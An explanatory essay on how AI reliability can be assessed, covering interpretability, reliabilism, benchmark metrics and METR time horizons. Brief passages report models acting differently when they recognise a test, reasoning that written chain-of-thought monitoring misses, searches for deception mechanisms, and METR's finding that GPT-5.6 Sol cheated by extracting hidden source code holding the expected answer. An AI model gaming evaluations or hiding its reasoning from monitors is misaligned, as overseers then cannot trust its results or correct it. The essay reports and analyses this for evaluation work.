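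Scorzato's argument is strong against confidence scores and extrapolation to new conditions, but weaker against tests on randomly sampled demands. The 3/n bound requires representative and independent demands, an unchanged system and a correct judge, but no assumptions about the network's weights. Scorzato is right that nobody can define a model's range of application in a way that is certain to hold in the future, but this is because people's knowledge of the world is limited, so the same problem applies to simpler models.

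### Readable models for high-stakes decisions

Rudin (2019), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*, bases this recommendation on similar concerns. A post hoc explanation cannot match a complicated model everywhere, because if it did, people could use the explanation instead of the model. An explanation that agrees with the model on 90 per cent of cases is wrong about the other 10 per cent, and the user may not know which cases those are.

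Rudin also disputes the common belief that readable models are less accurate. On data with meaningful columns, such as age or number of previous offences, carefully built simple models are often as accurate as complicated ones. Rudin's example is a short list of rules using age, sex and criminal record, which predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary risk score that US courts use. A defendant can check whether someone applied the rules correctly, but a typing error in the inputs to a secret score can go unnoticed.

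The comparison supports using the rules, but it does not show that readability lowers the failure rate, since the two models were about equally accurate. Readability gives people a chance to notice and contest mistakes, and there is some evidence that experts can use this to improve results. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites work on concept bottleneck models, which first predict concepts that people have specified and then base their output on them. When experts corrected the intermediate concepts in a model that graded knee arthritis from X-rays, its performance improved significantly. But the experts have to choose the concepts in advance, and a set chosen for one task does not easily transfer to another.

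### Rare failures

Interpretability researchers at companies that build language models make a different case for understanding, based on rare but serious failures. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, argued that organisations avoid using AI in many financial and safety-critical settings because nobody can set firm limits on its behaviour and a few mistakes could do great harm. He hoped interpretability would help engineers put bounds on the possible errors.

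A failure rare enough to be missed in testing can still happen often in use. If a model fails on one request in ten million and receives 100 million requests a day, it fails about ten times a day. A test of 30,000 requests has only a 0.3 per cent chance of including at least one failure.

Larger tests may not solve the problem if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, because the test requests are then unrepresentative. Barez and colleagues also point out that behavioural tests can confirm that a model has a dangerous capability but cannot verify that it lacks one. They say engineers most need mechanistic analysis for tasks such as verifying that a capability is absent and providing guarantees that hold beyond the inputs tested.

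Black-box monitoring may also be getting harder. Many language models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and developers read it for signs of trouble. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Someone who reads only the written reasoning would miss problems that arise in the unwritten part.

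These are good reasons to look inside a model, but a claim that something is absent requires a very thorough search. Barez and colleagues imagine a team that examines 30 per cent of a model's computations and finds no mechanism for deception. Suppose an assessor had put the chance of such a mechanism at 10 per cent, thought it equally likely to be anywhere in the model, and was sure that the team would recognise it. After the search, the chance is

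0.1 × 0.7 / (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9) ≈ 7.2 per cent.

The search has reduced the assessor's doubt by less than a third, even with a perfect tool. In practice, tools miss things, and researchers struggle to say what fraction of a model they have examined.

Anthropic's interpretability team once had complete coverage as its long-term aim. Lindsey reports that over the past year the team has shifted substantially towards research that could help safety work immediately or within 18 months, such as monitoring models and investigating the causes of misbehaviour. This work may catch some rare failures but cannot show that none remain.

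### Reliability without transparency

The main philosophical alternative is computational reliabilism, which *Beyond Transparency* (Durán, 2026) extends from computer simulations to machine learning. It builds on reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. For example, people who know nothing about optics can be justified in trusting their eyesight. Durán argues that a person is likewise justified in believing an algorithm's output if a reliable system produced it. A system is reliable if it would give correct outputs most of the time over an appropriate range of cases, so a good track record is only evidence of reliability.

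Assessors judge reliability from indicators that do not require them to trace the algorithm's workings. Durán sorts these into three groups:

- Technical performance includes validation, error rates, the handling of data and the history of similar software. The Therac-25 radiotherapy machine, which gave patients overdoses of radiation, had poorly tested software, cryptic error messages and no backup safety mechanism.
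- Scientific practice covers the expert knowledge and established theory that developers build into a system.
- Social scrutiny covers replication and debate. After a system called BenevolentAI suggested the arthritis drug baricitinib for COVID-19, other researchers warned that it could harm patients with weak immune systems.

Durán's main example shows why accuracy is not enough. In 2016, the computer scientists Wu and Zhang trained a network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to separate criminals from non-criminals. It scored 0.954 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. When they retrained it with random labels, its accuracy fell to 48 per cent, which they took as evidence that the original result was not due to overfitting. Durán still judges the system unreliable, because it has no connection to any accepted theory of crime, and what counts as a crime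 depends on law and society.

Durán argues that transparency would not have exposed the problem. It could show that the network used the curvature of the mouth and the distance between the eyes, but not that these features are poor evidence of criminality. This underrates explanations, because a critic who knows which features the network uses can make a specific objection. Durán concedes in a note that an explanation might reveal that the network ignored everything scientifically relevant. The critic still needs outside knowledge to recognise the fault.

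Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, accept much of computational reliabilism but amend it in three ways. First, they argue that reliability depends on the user as well as the machine, because the belief forms in the user's mind. If a rescue robot's screen shows "door, 100%", a novice may take this as certain, while a developer who knows the system's limits will be more careful. The same output can therefore be part of a reliable process for one person and an unreliable one for another.

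The required success rate should also rise with the moral stakes. Durán's standard of success "most of the time" might be enough for a film recommendation but would be far too low for the rescue robot, which maps radiation for police officers investigating a possible bomb laboratory. The map shows radiation from solid objects only, so an officer who does not know this could walk into a contaminated room that looks safe.

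Most users cannot assess Durán's indicators themselves and have to rely on certifiers. Schmidt and Blatt argue that certifiers need a "construction model", which describes the main components and design choices, how the components interact, what problems the developers expect and what they have done about them. Computational reliabilism therefore cannot avoid transparency altogether.

The construction model is a modest requirement, since engineers could write one for a pedestrian detector without knowing what any part of the trained network represents. Raising the threshold with the stakes has larger consequences, because testing contributes less as the acceptable failure rate falls and the other indicators have to contribute more. Durán acknowledges that indicators can conflict, vary in relevance and be hard to measure, but does not say how to weigh them. This leaves an assessor with no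 clear way to turn them into the prior confidence that a Bayesian calculation requires.

### New conditions and poorly understood drugs

Durán's indicators help less when a system moves to new conditions. According to Durán, IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, did well in the United States. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its recommendations matched or nearly matched those of local doctors. Doctors in different countries may reasonably prefer different treatments, so a mismatch does not prove that the system was wrong. Durán concludes that a system may be reliable only locally.

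That conclusion is sensible, but an assessor needs to know where the boundary lies before the system crosses it. Experts can sometimes locate it, and an oncologist could have warned that hospitals differ in their treatments. They are less likely to help with a dependence nobody would think of, such as a pedestrian detector's reliance on the painted stripes on the road. Looking inside the network might reveal this dependence, and so might a test on unmarked roads, if someone had a reason to run it.

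One difficulty for Scorzato's position is that people trust many drugs they do not understand well. Doctors have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades without an agreed account of how it works. Scorzato exempts systems whose outputs someone checks independently, so a network may propose candidate drugs as long as a trial then tests whether they work. But the trial can also justify trust in a drug whose mechanism nobody knows.

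A randomised trial can estimate its error without accounting for everything unknown about the body, because the estimate rests on a few assumptions, namely that researchers assigned the drug at random, that the participants resemble future patients, and that the drug stays the same. Researchers could test a diagnostic network in much the same way, and Schmidt and Blatt suggest that certifiers use something like clinical trials. If the error estimate for a drug can leave out much of what is unknown about the body, it is hard to see why the estimate for a network must include every weight. Scorzato's argument therefore seems to set too strong a general condition for assessing reliability.

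The comparison with drugs has limits, though. Pharmacologists who do not know how a drug works still know its chemistry, its dose and how the body clears it. Networks can also be sensitive to differences that no person can see. In an adversarial example, someone makes such a change to an image, and the network misclassifies it with more than 99 per cent confidence. Scorzato takes these cases as evidence that small details can matter. A trial on ordinary images is weak evidence of how a network will handle images that someone has chosen to make it fail.

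Drugs also fail in conditions that their trials did not cover. Thalidomide, a sedative that went on sale in the 1950s, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children whose mothers took it during pregnancy. Governments responded by requiring stricter testing and closer monitoring, but did not require manufacturers to explain how every drug works.

### Causes in the world

Another argument for understanding concerns causes in the world rather than causes inside the network. A predictor that relies on a cause of the outcome should keep working when other things change, whereas one that relies on an effect of the outcome may not.

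An invented example shows why. Suppose that heavy rain falls on 10 per cent of days in a city, and that a certain road floods on 80 per cent of those days and 2 per cent of other days. Road crews put up a warning sign on 95 per cent of days with a flood and, by mistake, on 1 per cent of days without one. One program uses the cause, predicting a flood whenever it rains heavily, and another uses the effect, predicting a flood whenever the sign is up.

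The road floods on 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 9.8 per cent of days. The rain program is wrong when heavy rain causes no flood or when a flood comes without heavy rain, which happens on 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 3.8 per cent of days. The sign program is wrong on 0.098 × 0.05 + 0.902 × 0.01 = 1.4 per cent of days, so it is more reliable in this city.

Now suppose the programs move to a second city with the same weather and drainage, but crews there put up the sign for only 20 per cent of floods. In a third city, crews work as they do in the first, but heavy rain falls on 30 per cent of days.

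| City | Errors of the rain program | Errors of the sign program |
|---|---|---|
| Original city | 3.8% of days | 1.4% of days |
| Slower road crews | 3.8% of days | 8.7% of days |
| More heavy rain | 7.4% of days | 2.0% of days |

Slower crews do not affect the rain program, because the chance of a flood given heavy rain is still 80 per cent. Statisticians call this property invariance. The sign program fails because the link from flood to sign has weakened. In the rainier city, rain causes floods exactly as before, but the rain program makes almost twice as many errors because more days are hard to predict. An invariant causal relation therefore does not guarantee a constant failure rate. Even the relation between rain and floods would change if the drains were different.

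Which program is better thus depends on what changes between cities. In *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) tested this on 16 prediction tasks using tables of data about health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. For each task, they selected the features that plausibly cause the outcome, trained models in one domain and measured their accuracy in another. On every task, models that used all available features were more accurate in both domains than models that used only the causal features. The causal models lost no less accuracy when moved to the new domain. Specialised methods for learning causal relations did no better than standard models trained on those causal features.

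This is strong evidence against discarding non-causal features as a general way to make a predictor more reliable. Selecting causes from background knowledge is difficult, but the findings held up when Nastl and Hardt allowed for misclassified features. The result depends more on which changes the datasets contained. If none of those changes broke a useful link as badly as the slow road crews did, ignoring effects would have done little to make a model more reliable.

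Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) raise a related objection in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*. They argue that many popular benchmarks cannot show the benefit of removing spurious correlations, because the correlations do not change enough between training and testing. How often they change enough to cause harm in actual use remains an open question. If such changes are rare, a model that uses every feature may fail less often overall but do much worse when one occurs.

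Using a predictor can change the conditions that made it accurate. Durán describes a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk. The prediction was statistically accurate, but it reflected differences in the care patients received. If a hospital used the rating to send patients with asthma home, they could lose the care that had kept their risk low. A doctor who knows why these patients do well can foresee this problem, but testing the model on past records would not reveal it, because its predictions match those records.

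### Proofs that use a network's structure

The role of understanding is easier to measure in mathematical proofs about small networks. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studied 151 small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Each was trained to find the largest number in a short list. The simplest way to prove such a network's accuracy is to run it on every possible list and count the errors. With four numbers and 64 possible values for each, there are 64⁴ lists, or about 16.8 million.

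A shorter proof uses how the network works. These networks attend most to the largest number in the list and then copy it to the output. A proof that shows both steps work well enough for a whole group of lists doesn't have to check each list. Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies and compared their length with the accuracy each could guarantee. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the network, and more faithful understanding gave tighter guarantees.

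The proof is one of the clearest demonstrations that understanding can contribute directly to a reliability claim, because it removes uncertainty about which inputs cause failures. It does not establish how often each input will occur in use, so the operational profile remains an assumption.

Proofs about larger networks are difficult because explanations leave small errors unaccounted for. If those errors have no pattern, a proof has to assume that they all add up in the worst direction. With 100 errors of at most 0.01 each, the sum will typically be about 0.1 or less if their directions are random, but the proof has to allow for a sum of 1. Gross and colleagues identify this build-up as a key challenge.

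Wu, Jaburi and colleagues later extended the method to a different mathematical task in *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations*. They studied networks with one hidden layer that had learned to combine elements of a mathematical group. For a group with 120 elements, their proofs ran three times as fast as checking every input and guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 per cent of the networks. Two earlier explanations of such networks had produced no useful guarantee. Barez and colleagues cite this sequence of papers as an example of careful explanations that later work showed to be incomplete.

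These tasks are much simpler than the tasks language models usually perform. They have a precise definition of a correct answer and few enough inputs for a computer to check them all, and a language model's tasks usually have neither property. Barez and colleagues report that most methods for tracing computations in large models still explain the choice of a single token (a word or part of a word) and have difficulty with behaviour that unfolds over a long answer.

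### Judging interpretability by its results

Several recent papers take the middle position that interpretability can support a reliability claim if its findings pass tests too. Lee and colleagues argue that interpretation can be a form of evaluation if its claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. An experiment could prove a falsifiable claim wrong. A reproducible claim holds up when researchers repeat the analysis or vary the data, and a predictive claim identifies in advance which new inputs will cause problems.

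One example is a translation system that turns "the doctor" into the masculine Spanish form, "el doctor". Suppose researchers find a neuron that causes the system to choose the masculine. If every doctor in their data is a man, and every man a doctor, the neuron might detect either doctors, which would suggest bias, or men, which would not. Researchers can test this with sentences in which the doctor is a woman, because the two interpretations lead to different predictions there.

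Lee and colleagues rate four families of methods against their standards:

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention patterns | No | No | No |
| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

No family meets all three standards. The ratings are judgements from a position paper, not results from a shared experiment, but some experiments have also found explanations unstable.

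Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, propose a more practical standard, which judges interpretability research by whether its findings lead people to take useful actions they would not otherwise have taken. Under this standard, a paper should say precisely what to do and show that it works. It should also compare the result with simpler alternatives, such as rewriting a model's instructions or training it further, because a method that beats only other interpretability methods may still not be worth using.

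Orgad and colleagues acknowledge that many lines of research have not been decisively shown to outperform alternatives. At a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8 per cent of submitted papers were flagged as insufficiently actionable by at least one reviewer. Orgad and colleagues also discuss an objection from the researcher David Bau, who defends curiosity-driven research because nobody can yet tell which techniques will prove useful. They agree that such research has value and do not ask every study to produce an immediate application.

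Industry research has moved in the same direction. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team shifted from ambitious reverse-engineering to trying to solve specific problems directly and measuring progress empirically. Anthropic changed its priorities in a similar way a year later. These decisions show what two leading teams expect to be useful, not that the new work makes systems more reliable.

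The November 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues finds that many studies rely on the "largely untested" assumption that understanding how models work makes them safer. Researchers have extracted features, traced computations and altered models' behaviour, but they often have not shown that this improved results on a safety task, or that other methods could not have done equally well. Fazl Barez also co-authored the two 2026 position papers, so agreement among the three works is weaker evidence than agreement among independent groups would be.

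The survey still predicts that mechanistic analysis will probably remain indispensable in the near term, because it can diagnose failures that behavioural tests miss. This claim is stronger than the survey's own assessment of the evidence supports. The survey also says that better training might eventually prevent the failures that now require inspection, and reports that researchers disagree about whether this will happen.

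## Benchmark measurements of reliability in current AI systems

Most published measurements of AI reliability come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a standard scoring method. Many recent benchmarks test agents, which are language models that use tools such as web browsers and databases to carry out multi-step tasks. Developers usually report an agent's average success rate from a single run of each task. This average estimates the chance of success on a random task from the benchmark, but it does not show whether the agent would succeed again on the same task.

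Suppose two agents each attempt 100 tasks many times, and each succeeds on 90 per cent of its attempts. The fixed agent always solves the same 90 tasks and never solves the other ten. The variable agent solves every task nine times in ten. Write p for an agent's chance of success on a given task, and assume that repeated runs are independent. Three measures, each averaged over all the tasks, tell the agents apart:

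- pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds
- pass^k = p^k, the chance that all k runs succeed
- outcome consistency = (2p − 1)², which is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails on a task, and 0 if it succeeds half the time.

| Measure | Fixed agent | Variable agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 90% | 90% |
| pass@8 | 90% | over 99.99% |
| pass^8 | 90% | 43% |
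| Outcome consistency | 1.00 | 0.64 |

Both agents have a 10 per cent probability of failure on demand for a single request drawn at random from these tasks, but they suit different uses. With the fixed agent, developers can identify the ten tasks it never solves and give them to a person. The variable agent is more useful to someone who can easily recognise a correct answer, because a second or third attempt usually succeeds.

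Real agents fall between these extremes. The web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the AI evaluation non-profit METR, reports how OpenAI's GPT-5 performed on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of these tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### Four dimensions and twelve metrics

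Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured more than whether outcomes were repeatable. Drawing on practice in fields such as aviation and nuclear power, they divided reliability into four dimensions and defined twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1.

| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | (2p − 1)², averaged over tasks |
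| Consistency | Action types | How similar the mix of actions is from run to run |
| Consistency | Action order | How similar the sequence of actions is from run to run |
| Consistency | Resources | How little cost, time and other resource use vary |
| Robustness | Faults | Success rate with simulated tool failures, divided by the normal rate |
| Robustness | Environment | The same ratio after changes to data formats and tool interfaces |
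| Robustness | Prompt | The same ratio with reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration | How closely stated confidence matches the success rate |
| Predictability | Discrimination | How often successes have higher stated confidence than failures |
| Predictability | Brier score | 1 minus the mean squared gap between confidence and outcome |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks without a rule violation |
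| Safety | Harm severity | 1 minus the average severity of violations |

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, with predictability measured by the Brier score. Rabanser and colleagues exclude safety from this average because an agent that behaves well 99 per cent of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1 per cent would still score highly. They recommend treating any decline in safety as a violation of a separate, hard constraint.

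Their safety score only partly avoids the problem, because it combines the frequency and severity of violations into one number. The score equals 1 minus the product of the violation rate and the average severity, where a minor violation has a severity of 0.25 and a major one has a severity of 1. An agent therefore scores 0.99 whether it commits major violations on 1 per cent of tasks or minor violations on 4 per cent. Anyone setting a hard limit would need to examine major violations separately.

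### Calibration and discrimination

An agent that can tell when it is likely to fail is easier to use safely, because a person can check the doubtful cases. This requires both calibration and discrimination. A well-calibrated agent succeeds, for example, on about 80 per cent of the tasks for which it states 80 per cent confidence. An agent discriminates well if its confidence is higher on the tasks it solves than on the tasks it fails.

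In the invented example below, three agents each solve 70 of 100 tasks. The calibration score is 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and success rate. The discrimination score is the chance that a randomly chosen success had higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half.

| Agent | Stated confidence and results | Calibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
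|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 70% on all 100 tasks, of which 70 succeed | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| Y | 95% on 70 tasks, which all succeed; 85% on 30 tasks, which all fail | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Z | 90% on 50 tasks, of which 45 succeed; 50% on 50 tasks, of which 25 succeed | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.83 |

Agent X is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not help a user decide which answers to check. Agent Y is badly overconfident, but a user who has learned to accept only its answers with at least 90 per cent confidence will accept no wrong ones. Y still ranks last on the Brier score, which combines calibration with discrimination (how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones). An evaluation for a deployment that depends on this separation should therefore report discrimination as well as the overall reliability score.

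### Results for 15 models

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. The models were released between early 2024 and mid-2026, and the newest included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing, handling files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates customer service. They used only the 26 of its 50 airline tasks that earlier researchers had verified as free of errors.

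Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to zero where the model allowed it. They also had GPT-4o reword each instruction in five ways, injected tool failures with 20 per cent probability, and changed details such as the format of dates. After each task, the agent rated its own confidence. A language model then judged whether the agent had broken rules, for example by changing a booking without authorisation.

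Over the 24 months of releases, accuracy rose substantially, while overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. The dimensions of reliability differed considerably.

Outcome consistency remained low, as agents often solved a task in some runs but failed it in others. They tended to take the same types of action in each run but in a different order. Their use of computing resources also varied widely, especially on GAIA. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones.

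Most models scored close to the maximum on robustness to tool failures and changed data formats. Reworded instructions lowered performance more, by amounts that varied widely between models. Oddly, an agent can recover from a failed database call and then fail because a customer rewords the same request.

Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, and Claude models did particularly well. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench, but it did not improve noticeably on GAIA and was worse there in some of the newest models. Recent models also broke fewer rules on τ-bench. The most common violation was a wrong charge or refund, and serious violations were rare.

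Errors in a benchmark can make agents look less reliable than they are. When Rabanser and colleagues compared agents' results on all 50 airline tasks with those on the 26 verified ones, accuracy was much higher on the verified tasks, and predictability and safety were better for almost every agent. An agent that confidently gives the right answer looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. Consistency and robustness did not reliably improve, so errors in the answer key do not explain the agents' low consistency.

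### How much weight the results can bear

The study is good evidence that accuracy alone doesn't adequately summarise an agent's behaviour. It is weaker evidence that agents have become only slightly more reliable, partly because its consistency score counts repeated failure as consistent. An old model that fails a hard task on all five runs has a consistency of 1 on that task, while a new model that succeeds on four of the five has a consistency of only 0.36. Yet the new model is far more reliable in the usual engineering sense, since its estimated probability of failure on demand is 20 per cent, compared with 100 per cent for the old model.

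This may also partly explain why small models do well on consistency. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that large models can solve a problem in more ways and so vary more from run to run. But a small model that fails the same hard tasks every time would also score well.

Other metrics rise with accuracy. An agent that always states 100 per cent confidence has a Brier score equal to its success rate, so it becomes more "predictable" just by solving more tasks. The metrics are therefore not fully independent of accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues describe them that way. They acknowledge that there are other ways to separate reliability from accuracy. They present their definition of reliability as a working one for measurement, not a replacement for the classical definition.

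Using only five runs per task also makes inconsistent agents look somewhat more consistent than they are. An agent with a 50 per cent chance on every task has a true outcome consistency of 0, but its expected score from five independent runs is 0.2, because four or all five runs of some tasks will have the same outcome by chance. The variable agent's expected score is 0.71 instead of 0.64.

The number of tasks limits what the study can show about failure rates. Even if an agent solved all 26 airline tasks and those tasks were a random sample of customers' requests, the 95 per cent upper bound on its probability of failure would be about 11 per cent. The bound for a perfect result on GAIA's 165 tasks would be 1.8 per cent. Repeating the same tasks five times does not lower these bounds much, because the repetitions are not independent demands. Benchmark tasks are also not a random sample of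 anyone's requests, and they all count equally, unlike the cells in a profile-weighted estimate.

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge further weaknesses. They used one agent design per benchmark, and other tools and instructions might have given different results. The language model that judged safety can make mistakes. They set the temperature to zero, which removes a source of variation, so agents may be less consistent in products that use a higher setting. They did not test deliberate attacks.

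The newest models in the evaluation date from mid-2026, so it does not cover later ones such as Claude Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra. The dimensions of reliability improved unevenly among the 15 models tested, so their scores are a poor guide to the reliability of later models.

### Whether capability will make reliability follow

Rabanser and colleagues defend measuring reliability separately from capability on the grounds that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and that researchers keep designing harder benchmarks as agents improve. They accept that sufficiently capable agents will also be reliable, since an agent that solves every task is perfectly consistent, and is perfectly calibrated if it always states full confidence.

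The objection still has force when accuracy is high but not perfect, though it weakens quickly as accuracy falls. For a given average success rate, pass^8 is lowest when the agent has the same chance of success on every task, so an agent that averages 99 per cent has a pass^8 of at least 92 per cent. The minimum is 43 per cent at an average of 90 per cent, and 6 per cent at an average of 70 per cent.

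The objection still holds for someone whose needs stay the same, even if benchmarks get harder. An airline that wants an agent only to change bookings may see the agent's failures almost disappear as models improve. But many users will give a more capable agent harder work, where consistency is again a problem. An agent with high accuracy on a benchmark's original wording may also fail on other wordings, because the benchmark's average does not include them.

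How accurate an agent has to be depends on whether someone reviews its output. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds on 90 per cent of tasks but fails unpredictably on the rest can be a useful assistant to someone who reviews its work, but would be unacceptable if its output took effect without review.

### Task length and failure rate

Longer tasks give an agent more opportunities to fail. The simplest way to model this is with a constant hazard, or failure rate, as in the exponential model for equipment, but with time measured by how long a human expert would need. If h is the length of task that an agent completes half the time, its chance of completing a task of length t is

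success(t) = 2^(−t/h).

If an agent fails at a constant rate over the length of a task, and completes tasks of length h half the time, it completes tasks of length log₂(1/0.8) × h, or about 0.32 h, 80 per cent of the time. For 99 per cent, the length is log₂(1/0.99) × h, or about h/69. An agent that completes ten-hour tasks half the time would therefore complete tasks of only about nine minutes with 99 per cent reliability.

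METR's measurements can be used to test this model. An agent's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, which METR estimates by fitting a curve to the agent's success rates on a set of mostly software tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the method, found that 80 per cent horizons were roughly a fifth as long as 50 per cent horizons, whereas a constant hazard implies a third. METR estimates GPT-5's 50 per cent horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), on the forum LessWrong, reports an 80 per cent horizon of 25 minutes for the same model, a ratio of 0.18.

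The philosopher Toby Ord had proposed the constant hazard as a starting assumption and withdrew it in February 2026. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, credits an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted METR's data with a Weibull distribution:

success(t) = exp(−(λt)^k).

The hazard is constant if k is 1 and falls during the task if k is below 1. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every AI model and clustered around 0.6. Improvements in the AI models had mainly lowered λ, which reduces the hazard throughout the task, and had hardly changed k. The table applies both hazard models to GPT-5's 50 per cent horizon.

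| GPT-5's horizon | Constant hazard | Weibull with k = 0.6 | METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 137 minutes | 137 minutes | 137 minutes |
| 80% | 44 minutes | 21 minutes | 25 minutes |
| 99% | 2 minutes | 7 seconds | None |

The Weibull model is clearly closer at 80 per cent. Modelling choices could narrow the difference, since METR (2026) suggested in a March note that its 80 per cent horizons should perhaps be about 20 per cent longer, and possibly up to 50 per cent longer. Even the largest increase would raise GPT-5's ratio only to 0.27 if its 50 per cent horizon stayed the same.

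The hazard can fall because an agent is better at some tasks than others, not only because it becomes more careful as it works. Suppose that an agent has a 50 per cent horizon of ten hours on half of all tasks and 30 minutes on the other half, with a constant hazard within each half. Across all tasks, its 50 per cent horizon is about 97 minutes and its 80 per cent horizon about 20 minutes, a ratio of 0.21. GPT-5 always solved a third of tasks and always failed another third, which suggests that differences among tasks explain much of the falling hazard.

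The time a task takes humans is also an imperfect measure of its difficulty for an AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks, using a statistical model that allowed difficulty to rise unevenly with task length. They found that difficulty hardly rises between two and 30 minutes, and elsewhere rises almost linearly with the logarithm of human time. GPT-5's 80 per cent horizon lies in the flat stretch, where a small change in its success rate corresponds to a large change in task length. Their model predicted success on held-out tasks better than METR's smooth curve did.

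All these problems are worse for the 99 per cent horizon, which matters more for reliability. METR does not report this horizon because estimating it would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Ord notes that the Weibull curve gives a 99 per cent horizon one-twentieth as long as the log-logistic curve that METR uses does, although the two curves fit the existing data about equally well.

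Measuring long horizons has become difficult too. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, but *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the model had solved nearly all the tasks in the set. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

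METR (2026) also found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested with its standard agent design, so the model's estimated horizon depends heavily on how evaluators treat the runs in which it cheated. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. A benchmark that counted this as a success would overstate how often the model does the work its users want. By November, METR was reporting that capabilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

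The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human completion times and found that the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent. The horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The trend is useful for forecasting progress, but someone deciding whether to give an agent a two-hour job needs to know the horizon itself.

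METR's benchmark tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons extrapolated from METR's benchmark with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80 per cent success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. Part of the difference may come from the extrapolation, since the same models were not measured directly. Still, differences this large are a strong reason to run fresh tests before applying a benchmark's horizon to ordinary work.

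### Voting, checking and abstaining

Developers can try to make a model more reliable by adding steps around it, without looking inside. They can run it several times and take a vote, check its output with a program or a second model, or have it withhold answers that seem doubtful. Some of these steps correct errors, while others only keep doubtful answers from the user.

*LLM Reliability Layers Under Test*, an article in the software engineering magazine InfoQ, describes a test of six such steps. Voting and self-correction, in which a model reviews its own answer, identified doubtful records to withhold but did not recover lost accuracy. Deterministic checks, which apply fixed rules, did better than paid models. The article recommends that, where possible, a program look up a known value instead of having the model generate it. In τ-bench, wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation,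 so a program that calculates the amount might remove many of the errors.

Withholding answers makes accuracy misleading in another way. Suppose a system produces 1,000 records, 900 of them correct. A checking step withholds 80 of the 100 wrong records and, by mistake, 40 of the correct ones. The system releases 880 records, 860 of them correct, so its accuracy rises from 90 to 97.7 per cent. But the yield, the share of all records delivered correctly, falls from 90 to 86 per cent. A step that corrected those 80 errors and changed nothing else would raise both figures to 98 per cent. InfoQ recommends tracking yield for this reason, and found that the first step, extracting the information, limited the yield of the whole system.

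Voting can help only if an agent's mistakes vary between runs. Suppose every task has a yes-or-no answer, and the fixed and variable agents each give the majority answer from three runs. The variable agent's success rate rises from 90 to 97.2 per cent, because at least two runs are usually right. The fixed agent stays at 90 per cent, because its three runs all fail on the same tasks. Voting can also lower the success rate on difficult tasks. If each run has a 40 per cent chance of being right, the majority answer is right only 35 per cent of the time.

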